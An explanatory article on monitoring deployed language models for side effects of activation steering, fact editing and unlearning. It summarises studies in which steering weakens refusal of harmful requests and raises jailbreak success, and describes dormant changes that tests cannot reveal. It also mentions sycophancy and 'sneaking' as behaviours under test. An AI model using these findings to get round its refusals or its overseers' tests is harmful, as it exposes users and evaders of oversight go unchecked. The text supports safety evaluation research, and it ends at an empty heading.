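# Monitoring deployed language models for unintended effects of steering and editing their internals

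## How models are steered and edited, and where a monitor can look

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and developers have mostly changed that behaviour by training the model further. Since about 2022, researchers have also developed ways to change a finished model directly. They can add a steering vector to its internal state while it runs, overwrite a stored fact, or remove a body of knowledge. These deliberate changes, called interventions, are faster and cheaper than retraining. Anthropic used steering vectors in a commercial product, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. But an intervention can also alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. Monitoring means checking the model for these unintended effects, both before release and while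 people use it.

### Activations and the residual stream

A model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. It computes new activations for every token of every request, using the same weights each time.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave what is now the standard picture of how the layers connect. No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each one computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so that after layer ℓ

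h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (the output of layer ℓ).

They called this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a vector that a developer adds at layer 13 becomes part of the input to layer 14 and every layer after it.

Steering by adding a vector relies on the working assumption that models represent many concepts as directions in the space of activations. If φ is the direction for some concept, adding φ strengthens the concept, and the projection φ·h (multiply the matching numbers and sum them) measures how strongly the concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, treats this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples.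 It also describes the superposition hypothesis, on which a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and a push along one will usually be a small push along some others.

### Steering with a vector

Activation steering applies one formula at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual-stream vector, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. The weights do not change. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes the usual way to compute v, which is to take the model's average activation at the chosen layer on prompts that exhibit the desired behaviour and subtract its average on prompts that exhibit the behaviour to suppress.

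In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made the two sets of prompts as alike as they could. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, and they recorded the activation at that letter. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the two prompts share and should leave only the behaviour. While the model generated text, they added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, using a positive α to increase the behaviour and a negative α to reduce it.

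A toy case makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, the first tracking how warm the tone is and the second how readily the model agrees with the user. (Real dimensions carry no such labels.) A developer wants a warmer assistant. Two warm prompts give the activations (3, 2) and (5, 2), which average to (4, 2). Two cold prompts give (1, 0) and (1, 2), which average to (1, 1). So v = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1). Now a user's request puts the model at h = (2, 1):

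- with α = 1, h′ = (5, 2), the same point as one of the warm prompts;
- with α = 2, h′ = (8, 3);
- with α = −1, h′ = (−1, 0).

The developer asked only for warmth, but the warm prompts also happened to be slightly more agreeable than the cold ones, so v has an agreement component too. At α = 2, agreement has risen from 1 to 3, higher than in any of the four prompts used to build the vector. The point (8, 3) also lies well outside the states those prompts produced. It is an off-distribution activation, an internal state unlike those the model produces on ordinary inputs, so there is no particular reason to expect the later layers to handle it well.

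Values of α from different papers are not comparable, because some researchers first scale v to length one, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does. The toy v has length √10, about 3.2, so scaling it this way would make the push at α = 2 less than a third as long. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect of a fixed α also varies with the state the vector is added to and with what the remaining layers compute from the result. Plain addition also applies the same push however much of the behaviour is already present, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) stresses. For example, a request that already gets a warm answer receives the same push as one that gets a cold answer.

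### Removing a direction, and steering only sometimes

Instead of adding v, a developer can delete whatever part of h lies along it:

h′ = h − ((h·v)/(v·v)) v

For the toy request, h·v = 7 and v·v = 10, so h′ = (2, 1) − 0.7 × (3, 1) = (−0.1, 0.3), which has no component along v. An advantage of deletion is that it has no strength to tune, but zero is not necessarily a neutral value. The two cold prompts have values of 0.3 and 0.5 on the same scale, so deletion leaves the model "colder" than either. Deletion may also be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a single direction can switch the behavior on and off but may not capture everything in the model that affects refusal.

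Another variant leaves most requests alone. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put a switch into the formula:

h′ = h + f·α·v, where f is 1 or 0.

The switch depends on a second vector, the condition vector, which they also extract from contrasting prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones. If the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto the condition vector passes a threshold, f becomes 1 and the model adds v for the rest of the response. This allows rules such as "refuse if the request contains hate speech". Most traffic is then handled by what is effectively the unmodified model, so the side effects a monitor is looking for occur on requests that triggered the switch, correctly or by mistake. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes this method, calls side effects "collateral damage".

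A developer can also build a steering vector into the model's weights. Many components inside a layer compute Wh + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is a constant vector called the bias. Since W(h + αv) + b = Wh + (b + αWv), the developer can add αWv to the bias once and run no extra code afterwards. The tutorial *Implementing activation steering* describes this method and notes that the component must compute Wh + b, which the residual stream does not, and that the vector cannot depend on the request.

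### Editing a fact and unlearning a subject

A weight edit usually replaces one stored fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and illustrated it with an edit that makes the model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. ROME treats one weight matrix W in a middle layer as a lookup table. The input is a key k, a vector that represents the subject, and the output is a value, a vector that encodes what the model associates with that subject.

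To make the edit, ROME first computes k by averaging over short texts that end in the subject's name. It then searches for a value z that makes the model complete the sentence with "Paris", with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. Last, it alters the matrix so that k yields z:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ is proportional to the gap between z and the value W currently gives for k. C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia. Of all the matrices that send k to z, this one disturbs the other stored associations least, but it can still disturb them. For any other key q, the output shifts by Λ times (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, so a subject whose key overlaps with the Space Needle's gets a small shift in the same direction.

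A rank-one edit adds the product of a single column and a single row to a layer's weights. This regular pattern leaves a trace, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layers. The method requires access to the weights.

Unlearning aims at a whole subject. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Their method retrains a few layers on two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain, while a frozen copy of the original model serves as a guide. They minimise

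L = L_forget + λ·L_retain.

The training pulls the activations on the texts to forget towards the frozen model's activations plus c·u, where c is a fixed strength and u is the difference between the activations on "You are a novice at" some topic and on "You are an expert at" it. It pulls the activations on the texts to retain back to what the frozen model produces. The result is close to a steering vector trained into the weights, one that takes effect when the input resembles the texts to forget. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a badly chosen collection of texts deletes too much or too little, and that a badly chosen direction may degrade the model in unintended ways.

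Later work calls their approach Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that nobody can tell from the weights what RMU has changed, so a monitor lacks the clear pattern it can search for with ROME. Some unlearning methods don't change the weights at all. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes one that redirects activations as the model runs.

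### Side effects, hidden changes and dormant changes

A side effect is any change in behaviour that an intervention was not meant to cause. For example, a shop might steer its customer-service assistant to sound friendlier, and the assistant might then start granting refunds that the shop's policy excludes.

A hidden change is a change in the model that the current tests do not show. For example, if the assistant has also stopped telling customers about free repairs, the shop's test scores stay the same because the tests grade only the refund amount.

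A dormant change is a hidden change that alters behaviour only in contexts that were not tested. For example, the shop tests in English and the assistant answers every test question word for word as before, but customers who write in Portuguese get the wrong deadline for returns.

The missing repairs are there in the test transcripts for anyone who grades them more carefully. No amount of grading will turn up the Portuguese error, because the transcripts contain no trace of it. The shop would have to test in new contexts, or look at something other than outputs. (The idea has a formal version, which comes up later.)

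### Probes and AUROC

Monitors that look at something other than outputs usually use a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Most probes are linear, which means they compute a score w·h and compare it with a cutoff. In the toy case, if w = v, the warm prompts score 11 and 17 and the cold ones 3 and 5, so a cutoff of 8 separates them.

The score from a probe of this kind needs careful interpretation when the model is being steered. Adding αv raises the score by α(v·v), which is 10α here, regardless of what the model then writes. At α = 1, the toy request's score rises from 7 to 17, which is evidence that the vector was added but not that the reply is warmer.

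Researchers commonly grade probes by AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If the positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and the negatives 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on how common the positives are, so a probe with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when positives are rare.

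### Three points at which to look

A monitor can run before release, on each request as it arrives, or across traffic over time. Its access depends on who runs it. The developer has the weights and activations, while an outsider usually has an API, which takes in prompts and returns replies. Li and colleagues assume that such a user gets the output tokens and their scores (logits) but no activations.

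| Point of observation | What the developer can see | What an API user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Weights, activations and outputs, with and without the intervention, on any prompt | Usually nothing |
| On each request | The activations and output for that request, and whether a conditional switch fired | Their own prompt and the reply, sometimes with token scores |
| Across traffic over time | Outputs and stored probe scores from all users, hence rates and trends | Replies to prompts they send again and again |

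Before release, the developer can compare the altered model with a reference, the same model without the intervention. With steering, the developer can easily get the reference by setting α = 0. If the model picks the most probable token at every step, as in the set-up of *From Behavior to Mechanism*, token selection isn't random, so any difference between two outputs comes from α. The comparison can only reveal effects on prompts that someone has thought to test.

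Live requests provide real prompts but no answer key, and comparing each reply with the reference model's would mean running the model twice. But the model computes activations anyway, so a monitor can read them. The weights are of little use at this point. If the serving software adds a steering vector at run time, the weight files are identical to the original's, so checking them would not reveal the steering.

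A monitor that tracks traffic over time can detect changes that no single reply would show, such as a slow rise in refunds granted. It can also detect that an intervention has stopped working. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector that loses its effect raises no error, and they advise developers to keep tracking performance on live data. But users change too, so a shift in the figures may not come from the model.

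Researchers disagree about which monitoring methods to prioritize. The simplest is to run the same tests on the changed model and the reference model and compare the outputs. Some researchers think a developer can forecast side effects from the unmodified model before steering it. Others prefer to read activations while the model runs and flag states that look wrong, or to ask the model whether anyone has altered it. They disagree most about whether someone can change a model without any test showing it, and about whether live traffic can reveal a rare side effect and who would be able to see it.

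## What a monitor has to catch: the side effects measured so far

Which of these methods a developer needs depends on what steering and editing break. Some side effects appear in almost every reply, so the simplest test finds them. Others appear only on one kind of request, which the developer may never have tried. Outsiders can steer only models whose activations they can access, so most measurements come from small open models. The exact numbers may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

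### Loss of general ability

An early set of measurements came from a commercial model. In 2024 Anthropic found that turning up one direction inside Claude 3 Sonnet made the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. It found the direction with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks activations down into a very large number of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. That October, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* reported what else such steering changes.

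The researchers picked 29 features related to social bias and politics and steered with each one at nine strengths between −20 and 20. At every setting they ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Accuracy held up between about −5 and 5 but fell steeply outside that range, in some cases until the model was unusable. The same limits applied to all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

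A developer would quickly notice damage of that kind, but changes inside the usable range are harder to spot. Increasing the strength of one feature, active in text about gender bias, from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. Another feature, for anti-abortion views, increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature labelled as immigration-related changed them by only 3.9%. The labels describe the text in which a feature is active, and Anthropic concluded that this does not reliably predict the effect of turning the feature up. The figures are noisy (the team drew ten samples per question), and the 29 features are a tiny share of the millions available. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) later measured such cross-effects for every pair in a large set of behaviours.

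Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including plain prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each setting, they scored how clearly the replies expressed the intended concept, from 0 to 2, and averaged eleven measures of damage, including knowledge, mathematics, fluency, bias and refusal. Damage generally increased as the replies expressed the concept more clearly. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage. The average weights all eleven measures equally, and the methods ranked differently on different measures, so a developer who cares mostly about one measure could reach a different conclusion.

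Yang and colleagues' tests in other languages matter more for monitoring. They compared replies to English prompts with replies to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With a plain average-difference vector on the smaller model, the score for the intended concept rose by nearly the same amount, 0.314 points in English and 0.309 in the other languages. But relevance to the user's request fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. A developer who tested that vector only in English would have underestimated the damage in the other languages by more than half, and measuring the intended effect would not have revealed the problem. Eleven of the thirteen methods compared lost more relevance in the other languages than in English.

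Yang and colleagues also found that some weak vectors improved scores they were not meant to affect. Reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain, so the improvement came from the vector's particular direction rather than from small disturbances in general. A monitor that raises an alarm only when scores fall would miss these changes.

Steering can also leave exam scores nearly unchanged. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), steering with an average-difference vector at strength 20 lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's MMLU accuracy from 42.3% to 40.0% on 1,000 questions. The difference is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. Factual recall stayed flat up to strength 25 and dipped only at 30 and 40.

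A different measure, KL divergence, detected the change much earlier. It is zero when two probability distributions are identical and increases as they move apart. Between the steered and unsteered model, it rose from 0.019 at a strength of 10 to 0.076 at 20 and 0.303 at 40. Random vectors of the same strength produced more than half as much divergence at every setting, so a good part of the disturbance came from adding a vector of that strength, whatever its direction.

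I would not read the MMLU result as proof that nothing was lost, though.

 If the drop is real, a test would need about 4,000 questions before a drop of that size reached two standard errors.

### Loss of refusal

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and steering for an unrelated purpose can weaken that refusal. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested steering that a developer might use only to make a product more useful. They built two vectors from harmless data and added them to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. One vector was meant to stop needless refusals, and the other to make the model answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Both worked as intended. In Gemma, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

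They then sent each model the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. With the compliance vector, Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 38.5% of them, up from 2%, which is perhaps unsurprising because the vector was meant to suppress refusals. More surprisingly, the JSON vector raised Llama-2's rate from 0% to 11.5%, although a file format has nothing to do with safety.

Steering also made jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) more effective. One automated jailbreak method succeeded 77% of the time on the unsteered Llama-2, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector. Two other methods, tested on only 50 requests, showed smaller increases. The JSON vector's smallest increase, from 10% to 14%, was just two extra successes. The conference version of *Steering Externalities* extends the finding to vectors meant to improve truthfulness and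 reasoning.

Xiong and colleagues traced much of the effect to the start of the reply. They compared the steered and unsteered models' token probabilities at each position and found that the KL divergence was highest over the first few tokens, especially on harmful prompts. A refusal usually opens with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I can't". Each token depends on the ones before it, so a model that has opened with "Sure" or a JSON bracket tends to go on to answer. A monitor that can't check every token could therefore concentrate on the opening of each reply. The paper also maps the activations in two dimensions, and about 60% of the steered harmful prompts land among the harmless ones. This is weaker evidence, because the mapping technique (t-SNE) does not preserve distances.

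Even steering with a random vector can make a model answer harmful requests. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models with random directions and with SAE features for ordinary concepts. They tested the models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, all of which the unsteered models refused. The first version of the paper reported that random directions raised the rate of harmful answers to 2–27%, depending on the model. The February 2026 revision gives a range of 1–13%.

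Steering in random directions produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over all 100 requests. The steering vectors were large, half to three quarters as long as the model's average activation. But Llama's MMLU accuracy fell by less than 1% at the strength used, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have seen nothing wrong.

The SAE features also averaged 4.6% on Llama. On a single test prompt, they had produced compliance rates 1 to 4 points higher than random directions did, but over the full set they were no more dangerous than random directions. They are worrying because they look harmless. A feature for Portuguese made the model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a request it had refused. One of the most effective features represented "brand identity", which a company might want to turn up. Of 1,000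 features, 817 made the model comply with at least one request it had refused, and the most potent did so for 35 of the 100 requests.

It was hard to predict which requests a feature would unlock. Success in one category of harm poorly predicted success in another, so a developer can't establish that a vector is safe by trying a few harmful prompts. At an average rate of 4.6%, a test with five prompts would produce no harmful answers about four times in five. Harmful answers would also be rare in live traffic. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the same rate would produce 46 harmful answers per million requests.

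Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, built steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness and tested them on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, the rate of harmful answers rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was usually under 15 points, but steering Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness" raised the rate from 4% to 42%.

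Li, Fastowski and colleagues explain the steering vectors' effect on safety by their overlap with the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Jailbreaks succeeded more often with vectors that pointed against this direction and less often with vectors that pointed along it. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in its effect on one type of jailbreak, but in the smallest model it accounted for almost none. Each fit uses few data points (the published statistics for the smallest model imply about nine vectors). The effect on safety also shrank when the researchers removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, which is better evidence than the correlation.

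Korznikov and colleagues looked for the same overlap in their harmful SAE features and found almost none. The two results are compatible. Vectors built from contrasting prompts can pick up a refusal component by accident, just as the toy vector for warmth picked up some agreement, and that would explain the large shifts. Adding a large steering vector in an unrelated direction may disturb the later layers' computations, including refusal, and produce harmful answers a few percent of the time. If so, measuring the overlap before release can find the worst vectors with little compute, but a vector with low overlap may still be unsafe.

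### How a vector can pass two tests and fail the third

These results raise the question of which tests would have been enough. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, define specificity as the extent to which steering changes only the intended property, and they divide it into three parts:

- General specificity: the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity: it keeps the behaviour closest to the one being changed. If the aim is fewer needless refusals, it should still refuse harmful requests.
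- Robust specificity: it keeps that neighbouring behaviour when conditions change, for example when someone adds a jailbreak to the harmful request.

They listed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Most included some check of fluency or exam performance, but very few included a check of control, and none included a check of robustness.

Goyal and Daumé then tried five steering methods on four models of up to 8 billion parameters, with the aim of reducing needless refusals. One of the five, partial orthogonalization, was designed to avoid exactly the side effect in question. It finds a direction for needless refusal, removes whatever that direction shares with justified refusal, and deletes only the remainder from the activations. Its results on Llama-3.1-8B were as follows:

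| Test | Measure | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | Answers to harmless requests that look harmful (hard set) | 43% | 100% |
| General | MMLU accuracy | 55% | 54% |
| General | Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | 45% | 47% |
| Control | Safety score on plain harmful requests | 97% | 94% |
| Robustness | Safety score on harmful requests with a jailbreak added | 55% | 30% |

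Anyone who checked only the first four rows would have released this model. Safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 points for all five methods on all four models.

Part of the reason is how the researchers set the steering strength. They chose the value that gave the biggest gap between compliance with harmless-looking requests and compliance with harmful ones. The control test measures refusal on the same sort of harmful request, so the tuning had already selected for a good result on it, but the tuning did not involve jailbreaks.

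The other part of the reason is that adding a jailbreak to a harmful request moves its activations towards the region that harmless requests occupy, as Goyal and Daumé found. Steering makes the model more likely to comply with requests in that region, including disguised harmful ones. Tuning the vector on jailbreaks might help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect against new jailbreaks.

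A second experiment steered models to trust a supplied document over their stored knowledge. The models still answered correctly without a document, so they passed the control test. But they became easier to mislead with an irrelevant document, which any search tool might return in ordinary use, even without an attacker.

### Averages that hide which outputs moved

Even with the right test, a developer who looks only at the total score can miss a side effect. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler et al., 2025) compares steering against social stereotypes in pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, and in fine-tuned models, which have had further training. It reports that steering suppressed the stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. The aggregate scores hid this difference.

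Suppose that out of 100 replies, a model gives 40 that fit a stereotype, 40 that go against it and 20 that are off the subject. After steering, 55 replies go against the stereotype, and the developer reports an improvement of 15 points. The 15 additional replies may have replaced ones that fit the stereotype, leaving 25 of those and 20 off the subject. Or they may have replaced off-subject replies, leaving 5 of those and 40 that fit the stereotype. In the second case, the model produces as many stereotypes as before, but the reported improvement is the same.

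Raedler and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning squeezes activations into fewer directions, which entangles unrelated behaviours and makes steering less precise. Whatever the explanation, the finding is awkward for developers because almost every model the public uses is fine-tuned. A fairly easy remedy is for the monitor to store the count for each type of output as well as the score computed from those counts.

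### Weight edits: ripple effects and collapse

Editing a stored fact causes a different problem, because related facts may not change with it. After the edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, consistent answers would also place the tower in France and leave it off a list of Seattle's landmarks. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. ROME does nothing specific to produce them, since it links one key to one new value. When asked about Seattle's landmarks, the model may look up the key for Seattle, which the edit never targeted, and return the old answer.

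Meanwhile, facts that should stay put can move, because a ROME edit spills over to overlapping keys. For another subject's key q, the output shifts by

(z − Wk) × ((C⁻¹k)ᵀq) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The first factor is the full change made for the Space Needle, and the fraction is the share of it that the other subject receives. For example, if we leave out C for simplicity and k = (3, 4), a subject with the key (4, 3) gets 24/25, or 96%, of the change, and a subject with the key (4, −3) gets none. Real keys have thousands of numbers, and most overlaps are far smaller. The share depends on how similarly the weights store the two subjects, which need not match how similar they are in meaning, so a tester who checks only other towers could miss the subject that changed most. The next section describes an audit that looks for such shifts by comparing an edited model's outputs with the original's.

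A single edit occasionally ruins the whole model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), researchers used ROME to edit GPT-J, an open model, one edit at a time, restoring the original model before each edit. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to ordinary text. Some edits raised it to very high levels, and a model with high perplexity produced meaningless text. Perplexity is convenient to monitor because it requires no questions or answer key, but it would not reveal one wrong fact about one building, since that hardly affects the average over ordinary text.

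*The Fall of ROME* (2024) traced the collapses to an inconsistency in how ROME computed its keys. One part of the formula used keys averaged over texts with words before the subject, and another used the key for the subject alone. When the two differed enough, the divisor came close to zero and the edit became enormous. Using the same kind of key throughout removes the problem.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) reduces the spillover directly. Before applying an edit, it removes the parts that would act on a set of keys the developer wants to preserve, so the fraction in the formula above becomes roughly zero for those subjects. This protects the model's other knowledge only to the extent that the set represents it. Neither repair makes the model update other facts that should change with the edit, so a developer still has to test for missing ripple effects.

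The side effects in this section differ a great deal in how often they would appear, and therefore in where a monitor would have to look:

| What must be detected | How often it would show | Signal that would carry it |
|---|---|---|
| General decline from steering too strongly | On most requests | Exam scores against the reference model; incoherent replies |
| Slight shift that exams miss | On most requests, but too small to see in any one reply | KL divergence between steered and unsteered token probabilities |
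| Worse replies in other languages | On requests in those languages | Relevance and fluency, graded separately for each language |
| Shift in bias or opinion on another topic | On questions that touch that topic | Share of each answer over many questions, by topic |
| Weaker refusal of plain harmful requests | From a few percent to over a third of such requests, which are themselves rare | Replies to a large and varied set of harmful prompts, especially their first tokens |
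| Weaker refusal under jailbreaks | Only when someone attempts one | The same harmful prompts with jailbreaks added |
| Wrong type of output suppressed | Across the behaviour the developer steered | Counts for each type of output |
| Unrelated fact altered by an edit | On questions about subjects with overlapping keys | Overlap between keys; answers before and after the edit |
| Missing ripple effect | On questions that depend on the edited fact | Questions about the fact's consequences |
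| Collapse after an edit | On nearly every request | Perplexity on ordinary text |

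## The case for comparing outputs before and after

Most of the signals in that table come from running the changed model and the reference model on the same prompts and comparing their outputs. Researchers who favour this approach define a side effect as a change in behaviour. Since a language model's behaviour is its output, they argue, comparing outputs measures side effects directly, while activation readings measure something that may or may not lead to a side effect. The comparison also works the same way for steering vectors, weight edits and unlearning, because it needs no theory of what the intervention did inside the model.

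*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) gives a reason to distrust theories in which a direction inside a model simply stands for a concept. If such theories were right, a longer steering vector would produce more of its concept, and the sum of two vectors would produce both concepts. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. He also trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task but steer for an unrelated one when added together. He optimised the vectors to produce these effects, so his results show that the effects are possible, but not how often they occur with ordinary average-difference vectors. He advises developers to expect a network to respond to any intervention in a complicated way, and to concentrate on strong evaluations. A developer who tests a vector at one strength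 and releases it at another has therefore not tested the released model.

### Fixed test suites

The simplest comparison uses a fixed suite, a set of questions with a scoring rule that the developer runs before and after the change. The exams in the previous section are suites of this kind, but they mostly measure knowledge. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringControl*, assembled a broader one from 17 datasets, which they later renamed SteeringSafety. They steer three primary behaviours: harmful answers, demographic bias and hallucination (stating things that are false or unsupported). They never steer the ten secondary behaviours, and only check whether these move:

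- social behaviour: favouring certain brands, sycophancy, claiming human traits, and prolonging conversations to keep the user;
- reasoning: expert-level and school-level questions;
- handling of facts: common misconceptions, and "sneaking", which means shifting the meaning of a text while claiming to rephrase it;
- judgement: everyday morality and political views.

Siu and colleagues summarise each steering method in two numbers. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, averaged over the primary behaviours:

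effectiveness = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If steering raises the share of questions on which a model avoids hallucinating from 60% to 80%, effectiveness is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, which is half the possible improvement. Entanglement measures how much scores change on behaviours other than the target. For harmful answers, the researchers steered the models towards complying, so high effectiveness there means a successful jailbreak.

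In tests of five steering methods, mainly on three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, social behaviour and judgement changed most, while reasoning barely changed. This fits the earlier finding that exam scores can stay almost flat under steering, and it suggests that exams test the abilities steering is least likely to damage.

The direction of the other changes was hard to predict. Steering against hallucination shifted political views in opposite directions in two models. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods for reducing unsupported answers to factual questions also differed in how they affected the model's tendency to contradict supplied documents. It did so less often with a vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, and more often with contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues. A developer therefore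 can't rely on test results for a different vector just because it has the same purpose.

Comparing outputs can also help choose the vector. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any candidate that changed the model's token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions, as measured by KL divergence. When they dropped this check, entanglement rose in most cases, often to more than double. Conditional steering recovered much of the loss. It worked poorly for bias, probably because questions about bias resemble ordinary instructions, so steering turned on too often.

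A developer should look at effectiveness and entanglement separately as well as at their ratio, because a vector that does almost nothing has few side effects. One method had a ratio of effectiveness to entanglement above 7 for bias in two models, among the best in the study, although it reduced bias only a little. Small shifts in the most sensitive category would also be hard to see, because the suite has just 110 prompts for each social behaviour, and a share measured on that many prompts has a standard error of almost 5 points when it is near 50%.

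A larger suite would solve the sample-size problem, but it would still measure only the behaviours on its list. Siu and colleagues chose theirs sensibly, but such a list misses side effects that nobody would think to include, such as unprompted remarks about Albania.

### Searching for differences nobody listed

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) collect answers from the original and modified models before deciding which differences to look for. They then have another language model propose how the answers differ, and test each proposal on answers that weren't used to produce it.

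The first step is to sort a large collection of prompts, called a prompt bank, into groups on similar subjects. The study used three banks. Persona has 1,000 statements for each of 135 traits, such as agreeableness or a desire for power, and the model must answer whether it would say each one. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. BOLD has 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish. Persona is already grouped by trait. For the other two banks, software converted each prompt to a vector that represents its meaning and clustered the vectors, which gave 15 groups for TruthfulQA and 50 for BOLD.

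Both models then answer the same prompts under the same settings, in up to 112 tokens of free text. Because the prompts match, a difference between the two sets of answers can't be due to different questions.

For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and describes in at most 100 words how they differ. The instructions ask for differences in content more than style. GPT-5 would otherwise tend to repeat the most obvious difference in group after group, so the researchers regularly give it a summary of its earlier findings and ask for something else. Without this step, somewhat more proposals passed the later test, but the proposals overlapped more.

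A second model, Qwen3-Next-80B, judges each new answer. It receives the description and the answer, without being told which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits one model's side of the description. After 80 to 400 judgments, the researchers compute the AUC, which is about 0.5 for a useless description. They also compute the AUC on answers from the other groups to see whether the difference is general or specific to one subject.

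### Controlling false discoveries

With 135 groups there are 135 descriptions to test, and some will pass by luck. A p-value is the probability that a useless description would score at least this well. If the researchers accepted every description with a p-value below 0.05, about seven of 135 useless ones would pass. The audit would then report about seven nonexistent side effects for each harmless intervention, and readers would soon start to ignore it.

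Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the expected share of false findings among those accepted at or below 5%. The procedure sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with 0.05 × i/M. It then finds the last position where the p-value is below its limit, and accepts the findings up to and including that position.

If five descriptions have p-values of 0.004, 0.019, 0.031, 0.035 and 0.60, their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure accepts the first four because the fourth p-value is under its limit, even though the third is just over. A stricter rule that applied the 0.01 limit to every description would accept only the first.

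Smaller differences can pass when there are more judgments. When a description is useless, the AUC has a standard error of about 1/√(3N) for N judgments, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many judgments. Pope and colleagues estimate that the first of 135 descriptions to pass needs an AUC of about 0.72 with 80 judgments and 0.60 with 400. The required AUC falls once several descriptions have passed.

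An accepted description helps tell the models apart, but some of its claims may be false. GPT-5 often includes several differences in one description, and the judge may be relying on only one of them.

### Thirty-six planted personas

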